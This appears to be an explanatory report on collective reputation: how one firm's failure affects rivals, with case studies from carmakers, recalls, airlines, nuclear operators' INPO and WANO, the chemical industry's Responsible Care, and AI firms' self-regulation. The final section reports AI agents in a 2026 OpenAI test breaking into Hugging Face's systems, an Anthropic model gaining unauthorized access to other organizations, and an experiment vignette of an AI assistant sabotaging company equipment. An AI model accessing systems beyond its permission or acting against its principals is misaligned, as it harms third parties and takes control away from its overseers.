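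In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had equipped its diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, compared the other German carmakers with non-German ones. They estimate that the scandal reduced the value consumers placed on the other German cars by an average of $2,057, and that this spillover made those companies' annual US sales 34.6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

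An earlier draft by Bachmann and colleagues estimates that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. The main cause was damage to the reputation of German cars, and buyers turning away from diesel engines added to the loss. Some of Volkswagen's former customers bought from the other German companies, which offset all of the diesel loss and part of the reputational loss.

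The kind of failure probably explains much of the difference between China and the United States. The Sagitar recall concerned one model, and buyers had little reason to expect the same defect in a Toyota or a Ford. The emissions fraud gave people reason to ask whether other companies had cheated too, and other German carmakers also sold diesels and advertised German engineering. But Fang and colleagues included competitors of every nationality, while Bachmann and colleagues looked for harm to the German ones. Companies from other countries may have gained American customers at the same time.

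### Share prices after hundreds of recalls

Studies that average over many recalls disagree about whether competitors lose or gain. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer products by listed US companies from 2006 to 2010. Over the 11 days around the announcement, the recalling company lost 1.72 percent of its value on average, or about $286 million. Its competitors lost a little, though the evidence for this is weak. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports that competitors gained in the short term.

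Older studies disagree too. In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that drug and car recalls also reduced competitors' value, while a 1996 study of car recalls by Brad Barber and Masako Darrough found no clear effect on competitors.

The true average effect on competitors may be close to zero, with a sign that depends on which recalls a sample includes. Contaminated peanut butter and faulty defibrillators need not affect competitors in the same way. More informatively, Kini and colleagues found that competitors lost more when the recalling company lost more. If customers were only switching companies, competitors should have gained from the recalling company's losses. Other bad news about the industry on the same day could also produce this pattern, but it fits a spillover better than a rival gain.

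Share prices can mislead about how the 2007 toy recalls affected rival firms, because the result depends on the starting date. NBER's summary of the toy study, *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* (2009), reports that from May 22, when toy shares peaked, to the end of 2007, shares in companies with recalls fell 25.6 percent and shares in the others fell 7.6 percent. But shares in companies without recalls had risen 31.1 percent between early January and the peak, so they ended the year about 21 percent up. Shares in companies with recalls ended it about 11 percent down.

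In an event study, Freedman and his co-authors could not separate the effect of a company's own toy recall from the spillover from another company's, because 23 of the 25 recalls they examined had another toy recall within the surrounding 21 trading days.

### Recalls by trusted companies

Liu (2020), in *The Effects of Product Recalls on Competitors' Market Value and Recalling Firm's Reputation*, found that the more reliable people thought the recalling company was, the more market value its competitor lost. The loss was smaller if the competitor was also known for reliability. Liu and Varki (2021), in *The spillover effect of product recalls on competitors' market value*, report the same results for the US car industry and add that a competitor lost value even if it announced a new product after the recall.

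When a product fails, people look for a cause. They can easily blame a careless company's recall on its carelessness, but when a careful company fails, a fault in something the whole industry uses becomes more plausible.

Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that all carmakers share a hidden fault, and that such a fault would raise any company's yearly chance of a recall by 20 percentage points. Without the shared fault, a careless company has a 20 percent chance of a recall in a given year and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. Now one of them announces a recall. If it is the careless company, the probability of a shared fault rises from 10 percent to

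(0.1 × 0.40) / (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 18 percent

If it is the careful company, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.21) / (0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 70 percent

News of a product failure at a careful carmaker gives customers a much stronger reason to worry about every other carmaker than the same news about a less careful one. A competitor with a good record of its own has some protection because customers have separate evidence about its cars.

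Size may also explain the result, because companies known for reliability, such as Toyota, tend to be large, and their recalls make more news. Borah and Tellis's finding that complaints spread more from leading models to lesser ones could reflect size, trust or both. A trusted company also has more customers worth winning, which should increase its competitors' gains. Liu and Varki's result suggests that, for investors at least, these gains did not offset the spillover.

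### Air crashes

Airlines seem to lose few customers after a crash, even though passengers can usually choose another airline and a crash is far more frightening than most recalls. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand for an airline's flights after an accident with the demand expected without one. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and only weak signs of one afterward. The airline's shareholders had a statistically significant loss, but it averaged about $4.5 million, which was small compared with the accident's total cost to society. If few passengers leave the airline, its competitors can gain few customers from the crash.

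In 1998 the economists Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal studied competitors' share prices after airline crashes, comparing airlines by how much their routes overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. Competitors with more overlap did better, as one would expect if some passengers switched to them. The results also suggested that some people flew less, which hurt airlines whose routes did not overlap. Averaging all competitors together would have hidden both effects.

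Aircraft manufacturers lose more from a crash when people suspect the aircraft was at fault. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of the loss, so airlines' choices about which aircraft to buy probably contributed.

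### What predicts a loss or a gain

Similarity to the failed product both helps and hurts a rival. When the Camry fails, Honda stands to win the most customers because its Accord is the closest substitute, but the Accord is also the car buyers are most likely to suspect of the same fault. This may be why researchers who ask only whether competitors are "similar" get conflicting answers.

Fang and colleagues describe a psychological theory that separates the two effects. A recall brings related products to mind, but people think less of them only if they see the recall as evidence about those products. A company that sells a similar product but clearly does not share the fault should therefore gain the most. Other companies' Dora toys were in that position after Mattel's recall, because they appealed to the same children but were not painted figures.

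When rival firms share a supplier, buyers can reasonably suspect that their products share a fault. When Toyota recalled its accelerator pedals, General Motors (GM) offered incentives to Toyota owners who switched to a GM car. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the GM brands being promoted used the same pedal. Few buyers probably knew this at the time, so GM could gain from a fault it might have shared. Whether a competitor gains or loses in the first weeks depends on what buyers believe about its parts, and this can change if investigators later publish a parts list.

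Suppliers have little to gain from a customer's failure. Kini and colleagues found that the main suppliers of recalling companies lost 1.23 percent of their value, a clearer loss than competitors had. In *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (2025), Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues studied 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each and found that suppliers' shares fell by 0.40 percent on average. They left out recalls that regulators or the press had blamed on a supplier's parts, so these suppliers were not at fault. Suppliers that earned more of their revenue from the recalling carmaker lost more. A supplier can make up the lost orders only if it also sells to the companies that customers switch to.

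Competitors also need the capacity to serve new customers, which Airbus lacked in 2019. Car companies can often raise production or sell from stock within weeks.

Expected regulation pushes competitors' share prices down, whatever customers do. Congress responded to the toy recalls with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which applied to toy companies whether or not they had recalled anything. Freedman and his co-authors could not tell whether toy companies' share prices fell because investors expected lower sales or higher costs from regulation. Kini and colleagues suspect that fear of regulation is one reason competitors lost value along with the recalling company. A competitor can win customers from the failed company and still be worth less if it expects to spend more than the extra profit on new tests and packaging.

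## How industries that share the blame have policed themselves

A firm that expects to suffer for its competitors' accidents has a reason to watch how they run their plants. American nuclear utilities began doing so within a year of Three Mile Island. The world's nuclear operators followed after Chernobyl, and the American chemical industry after Bhopal. The organizations these industries set up differ most in what they can do to a member that ignores them.

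### The American nuclear operators

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and pay for it themselves. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book about the institute, takes its title from the founding chairman's description of nuclear licensees. INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to every American nuclear plant to watch the staff at work, look for weaknesses and rate the plant.

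INPO doesn't publish its reports or ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives every company's latest rating, by name. An executive at the bottom of the list sat among people whose companies would suffer if his plant failed.

Insurance gives the ratings financial consequences. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents, the failed plant's own insurance pays first, and the owners of all the other reactors must contribute if the damages exceed it. Utilities also jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. Jack Devanney, who argues for nuclear power on his blog, thinks Three Mile Island made utilities realize that they were insuring one another. He also says a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

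INPO has also appealed to the superiors of managers who ignored it. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had criticized the plant for years, took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left in 1988. An anonymous reader of Devanney's blog recalls that INPO got "a couple" of chief executives fired in its early years, but doesn't name them.

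The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can also turn to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The close relationship between the NRC and INPO has drawn criticism. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of making its own inspections, but it did find that the NRC had sometimes not warned plants about a safety problem because INPO already had. The campaign group Public Citizen later compared 56 confidential INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the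 NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated. Managers probably tell inspectors more when the report will stay private, but outsiders then can't check whether anyone fixed the problems.

### Whether INPO made American plants safer

American reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration. This share measures reliability, which is related to safety because a well-run plant has fewer emergency shutdowns. But reliability also earns money, and most of the gain came more than a decade after the utilities founded INPO, when many states were opening their electricity markets to competition.

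The accident record is also some evidence that American reactors became safer. They had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island failed, and they have run for nearly 5,000 since without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed, the chance that the only meltdown would come so early is about one in ten. But the NRC also tightened its rules and expanded its resident inspector program after the accident, so we can't tell from the record how much of any improvement was due to INPO.

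Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no outside group to compare its members with. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for the institute, gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit for 40 years of improvement.

The strongest argument for INPO's influence is that its inspectors had advantages the NRC's lacked. They had run plants themselves, they could press for performance well above the legal minimum, and the executives they criticized had to face their peers.

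INPO may matter more as the NRC cuts back its own oversight. In January 2026 the United States had 55 operating nuclear plants with 94 reactors, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the White House hopes to quadruple nuclear power by 2050. The NRC leaves oversight of some training programs to INPO. It also plans fewer inspections, which its commissioner Ho Nieh justifies by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Established utilities built that culture under close supervision, and any newcomers would still have to show that they share it.

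### The world's operators and Fukushima

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to do similar work across borders. It sends teams from other operators to review plants, and it collects reports of mishaps so that members can learn from one another. Soviet and Western operators both joined, so engineers could visit reactors that the host governments might not have opened to foreign inspectors.

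WANO has no worldwide regulator to call on and no common insurer that can refuse cover. Slides WANO presented in 2011 show how far some members fell short. Its teams had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once, but 21 stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years without one. About 30 reactors never reported any mishaps, although WANO asked for one report a year from each reactor. Sixty-two percent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to problems operators already knew about.

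TEPCO's peers had reviewed its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the reviews did not lead the company to prepare for a large tsunami. A lack of information only partly explains this. After a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, European operators strengthened their defenses against extreme natural events. Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Japanese operators knew about this and that TEPCO could and should have done the same. In 2008, TEPCO's preliminary simulations suggested that it had seriously underestimated the danger from tsunamis. The company did not follow up on the simulations and told Japan's regulator about them only on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

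Visiting operators might also have found little to criticize. In an addendum to its report on the accident, INPO (2012) describes TEPCO's two Fukushima plants as well maintained and well organized on the morning of the earthquake. It adds that no one expected or had prepared for what happened that day. That claim is generous to TEPCO, given the company's own simulations. INPO's account also suggests a weakness of peer review, since operators are good at judging maintenance and training but may share one another's assumptions about rare disasters.

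The same addendum was more critical of TEPCO's safety culture. According to International House of Japan (2026), it concluded that TEPCO might have coped better with the tsunami if its culture had stressed questioning assumptions. INPO reached this judgment only after the meltdowns. In 2014 the US National Research Council also called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor to the accident.

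Japan's regulator was no substitute for pressure from other operators, because it was not independent and failed to review TEPCO's simulations. In the United States, INPO could report a stubborn utility to a regulator with the power to close its plants, but operators in Japan had no comparable regulator to tell.

At the end of March 2011, the governing board of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) began setting up a commission to learn from the Fukushima accident. That October, members agreed to widen WANO's peer reviews to subjects such as emergency preparedness and to hold them every four years.

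### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had even more reason than the nuclear operators to worry about its reputation. King and Lenox cite polls in which favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Insurers also became warier after Bhopal. Barnett and King quote a 1985 report that underwriters were refusing to insure companies with any chemical operations, even operations that posed no hazard to the public.

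In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's main trade group, adopted a code called Responsible Care. All of its roughly 180 member companies, which made most of the industry's output, had to accept it. The code's ten principles and more than 100 management practices cover pollution, plant and worker safety, transport, customers and relations with neighbors.

Responsible Care prescribed procedures and let each company choose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for breaking the code, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."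 Part of the reason was antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish one another.

To find out whether the code reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the yearly reports of toxic releases that American plants must file with the government. They weighted about 250 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant with others like it:

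relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

If plants with 300 workers in one branch of the industry typically release 10,000 weighted pounds a year and one of them releases 12,000, that plant is dirtier than expected. King and Lenox averaged each company's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones, and measured how that average changed from one year to the next.

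King and Lenox found that the companies that joined were larger and better known, and also dirtier for their type of business. From 1990 to 1996, members did not improve faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. This stricter test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their releases more carefully.

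The weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined.

### Reputation without safety

Barnett and King's study of share prices, which found that spillovers grew after Bhopal, also covers 1990 to 2000, when Responsible Care was in force. The average accident in those years cost other chemical companies less than it had in the previous five years. The code also seems to have reduced the harm that accidents at member companies did to the rest of the industry.

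The fall over time has other possible explanations, since memories of Bhopal were fading and Congress was tightening the law. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that Responsible Care has much in common with rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act, which require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a catastrophic accident might look like and write a plan to prevent one. These rules applied to companies whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. The difference in accidents between members and other companies is better evidence that the code worked, because changes that affected everyone can't easily explain it.

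Both findings can be true if the code protected the industry's shared reputation without making its members cleaner. Barnett and King describe how this could work. Responsible Care's first requirement was that companies explain their risks to local people. They gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. If neighbors and officials already know that a plant handles dangerous gas, a leak there gives them less reason to panic about other plants. A trade group can also lobby against new rules more effectively than a single company can.

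But King and Lenox measured toxic releases, most of them routine, while Barnett and King looked at accidents that had injured or killed someone. The code may have prevented some accidents without reducing emissions, a question King and Lenox left for later research. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that members did no better than others on pollution, but no such evidence for accidents.

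Whether the calmer reaction was a good thing depends on how accurate people's earlier fears were. If Bhopal had made investors and officials think American plants were more dangerous than they were, the tours and advertisements corrected a mistake. If member plants were no safer than people feared, the code made it easier for a careless company to hide. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen," because companies that would otherwise have responded to pressure in different ways began to look alike. The companies with the most to hide would gain the most from joining, which fits the finding that members were dirtier than expected.

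An industry code that reassures the public also weakens companies' motive for having one. If advertising reduces the harm that one company's accidents do to the rest of the industry, the other companies have less reason to pay for inspections.

Responsible Care survived even though companies outside it also benefited. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which follows the chemical industry over ten years, found evidence that companies joined to sustain an institution that helped everybody, rather than to gain advantages open only to members. The largest companies have the most to lose from a bad collective reputation, so paying for the code can be worthwhile for them even if others contribute nothing. These results describe the code as it was in the 1990s, and the association has since required outside auditors to certify members' management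 systems.

### What the AI companies have

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. The table compares it with the older bodies.

| Feature | INPO | WANO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear utility | Operators of the world's nuclear plants | About 180 chemical companies | A few large AI companies |
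| Who checks them | Visiting operators | Visiting operators, sometimes more than ten years apart | The companies themselves | Nobody |
| What a member risks | Embarrassment before peers, loss of insurance, a report to the regulator | Embarrassment before peers | Expulsion, which the association never used | Nothing formal |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC, with inspectors at every plant | Varies by country | Government agencies, which did not enforce the code | New laws, without resident inspectors |
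| Shared insurance | Yes | No | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum's members are few enough to watch one another closely, as the nuclear utilities do. In March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and dangerous capabilities. The sharing is voluntary, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, found the agreement narrow and the details of its use unclear.

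The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote in May that the field was still in the early stages of developing ways to share information and to report and respond to incidents. Its publications up to July are mostly technical briefs and include no inspections or ratings of members.

One publicized use of the Forum has been against outsiders. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April to share what they know about Chinese efforts to copy their technology. Companies can cooperate on this without criticizing one another.

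AI companies also compete harder than the utilities that founded INPO. In 1979 an American utility usually had a monopoly in its own region, so it lost no customers by showing another utility's engineers how it ran a reactor. An AI company that lets in a rival's inspectors would show its methods to the firm most likely to use them. AI companies that adopted INPO's model would therefore probably need inspectors from outside the industry, or at least inspectors whom every company trusted to keep secrets.

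Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is patterned on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Li reports on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that the plans include support for outside testing of models before release, rules for reporting incidents, and accreditation of auditors. These would provide some of the checks that the Forum lacks.

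FINRA's power comes from the law, however. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to launch their authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

Governments have given the AI industry's self-regulation only part of the backing that the NRC gives INPO. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes laws in the European Union, California and New York that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Six American companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a commitment at the White House in September 2026 to strengthen their internal controls and accept independent audits. The commitment is only "morally binding," Duball reports in *White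 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that such voluntary rules will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Membership is unsettled too. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, will probably not be part of the first round of evaluations. If the public blames the whole field for one company's failure, the founders could face a backlash over accidents at companies they have no right to inspect.

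## Whether one AI company's failure is blamed on all of them

In experiments, people who read about one AI system's misconduct think worse of AI systems in general. If voters and lawmakers react the same way, a careful AI company will face backlash for a careless one's failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. American officials took legal action over the break-in only against OpenAI. Several politicians proposed rules for every large AI developer, but the break-in was only one of their reasons.

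### Experiments on blame

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two online experiments with American adults. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded harmful software onto company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' jobs. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its work. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to do various wrong things.

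The harmful version raised the average rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and the average rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that people generalized more readily from one chatbot than from one human assistant.

The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was a human, the rating of humans rose only slightly, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and her co-authors call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans.

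Judging other AIs by one AI's misconduct need not be prejudice. The participants had met thousands of people, so they learned nothing about humanity from one bad human assistant, but they had much less experience of AIs. In Tirole's model of collective reputation, too, outsiders judge a member by its group when they know little about the member. Even after reading about the AI's misconduct, participants rated AIs less likely to do wrong than humans.

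*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, most of them about mistakes in government services, with 3,724 people in total. In one, participants read a news article, adapted from a real one, about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost almost half of her weekly hours of home care. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person doing that job. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

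These participants may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes regardless of what had happened in Arkansas, but another of the experiments makes that less likely. When some people in that experiment were told that the algorithms had little in common with one another, the gap between algorithms and humans shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19. A general distrust of algorithms should have persisted despite that information. The gap disappeared when people read that a human supervised the algorithm.

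In a smaller experiment, participants read about a scandal in which an algorithm, a person or a brand caused wrong unemployment payments, then rated the chance that another algorithm, person or brand would fail. The averages were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand, so participants generalized less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another. How much a real failure affects other AI companies may therefore depend on whether the public hears that "an AI" failed or that OpenAI did.

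Neither team asked about rival AI companies, new laws or votes. Participants gave their ratings minutes after reading a short text, and nobody asked them again weeks later. The closest the experiments came to measuring behavior was asking whether people would apply for a public benefit, and people were less willing if an algorithm handled the claims. The experiments show that people easily extend blame from one AI to another, but not whether they would act on that blame after lawyers, lobbyists and other news had competed for their attention.

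### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. The table sorts the main political and legal responses by target.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Target |
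|---|---|---|
| Early August | Letter from 15 state attorneys general | OpenAI |
| Late August | First EU information requests under the AI Act | More than 30 companies |
| September 10 | Senate subcommittee inquiry | OpenAI |
| September | Plan for a bill to pause advanced AI | The whole field |
| September 24 | Bill for a federal AI Safety Board | The whole field |
| September 29 | Lawsuit by a private group | OpenAI |
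| September 30 | Senate hearing | OpenAI and the whole field |
| October | Reports of an EU inquiry into break-ins by AI agents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November 16 | Lawsuit by California | OpenAI |

### Action against OpenAI

The fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its announcement. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, describes the letter as a formal legal notice to keep every record of the break-in. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that the testing was safe.

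In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *OpenAI faces Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions. Altman declined an invitation to testify.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29 under the state's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

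California's suit is the most serious. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's view that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable." Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, also alleges that the company misled the public. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

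The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a judge counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much higher if the judge instead counted, for example, each misleading statement. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and either could cost far more than the fines.

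All of this fits the own-fault view, but officials had other reasons to single out OpenAI. At least eight states were already suing it over harm they blame on ChatGPT. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting, also notes that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in return for binding security commitments. He had no such agreement to enforce against Google or Meta.

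OpenAI replied much as Union Carbide had after Bhopal. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claim is partly true, since Anthropic's models had also got into other organizations' systems, but OpenAI, like Union Carbide, has an interest in spreading the blame.

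OpenAI also faced consequences outside the courts. Solender and Curi report that the break-in led it to slow the release of one of its models. Because AI companies compete to release the best model, a delay can hurt the company at fault and help its rivals.

### Proposals for the whole field

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks," on September 30. The break-in was the main example, but the proposals covered every developer, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, and stronger monitoring.

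Hawley wanted to make developers liable when their systems cause damage. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that lawmakers consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm even if it was careful.

A liability law would apply to the whole field, but the company responsible for a failure would pay most of the cost. A careful company would pay little unless its own agents did harm, although it might have to spend more on insurance. So a law that covers every company doesn't necessarily spread the blame among them. Mandatory testing is different, because every developer has to pay for it whether or not its systems ever fail.

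Two bills would have imposed burdens of that kind. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner that proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went further. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The pause would restrict companies that had no incident as much as it restricted OpenAI.

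The strongest argument against such measures was about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, said that lawmakers were "between a rock and a hard place," since slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

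The fear of losing an AI race to China protects AI companies from the most damaging kind of spillover, in which one company's failure leads to limits on all of them. A senator who fears China can still punish OpenAI, but has a reason not to slow down Google as well. Germany's nuclear companies had no such protection in 2011, because few voters thought the country would lose a race if it closed its reactors.

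In Liu's account, these senators argued about what the Chinese government would do, and none pointed to anything it had done because of the break-in. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported California's lawsuit neutrally, as a dispute between the state and OpenAI, and did not mention Chinese companies or rules. This coverage is weak evidence, but it shows no sign of a Chinese backlash against AI.

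### The European requests

The European Union looks at first like a better case of spillover. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to August 24, about a month after OpenAI's announcement. Mills dates them to September 1 and says they went to more than 30 companies. Most of these companies had no part in the break-in.

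But the EU had planned the requests before it happened. According to Agence Europe, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already said that they would become mandatory once the office's powers took effect in August. Many of the requests also had nothing to do with rogue agents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports many questions about copyright alongside those about security.

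The break-in may have changed what the office asked about. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission wrote that the rules addressed risks that had recently drawn public attention, including AI acting outside human control. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss such incidents. Both responses concern the whole field, but neither has burdened companies that had no incident with more than some paperwork.

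Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations. Anthropic's inclusion is not clear evidence of spillover, because one of its own models gained unauthorized access to three organizations. If regulators had blamed the whole field for OpenAI's failure, they would have investigated Google too, and no report suggests that they have. It is still unclear whether the AI Office would have examined Anthropic so closely if the Hugging Face break-in had not come first.

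Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Some lawyers think the investigation may fail, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not cover future incidents. If the lawyers are right, the companies at fault would escape punishment under the existing law. The EU might then close the gap with new rules for all AI companies, so the others would be affected years after the failure.

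### Companies with no incident

Neither the American legal actions nor the reported EU inquiry named Google, Meta or xAI. So far, the consequences for these companies are mostly potential, such as the bills in Congress. The White House commitment of September is more immediate, and it also covers Meta and xAI, which had no part in the break-in.

It is hard to tell whether rivals gained. Customers frightened by the news could have moved from OpenAI to Google or Anthropic, but customers also move because of new models, which AI companies release every few weeks. Anthropic's own incident also made it a less obvious choice. Share prices don't help much. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect of a change in investors' view of AI safety would be hard to separate from the other reasons their shares move.

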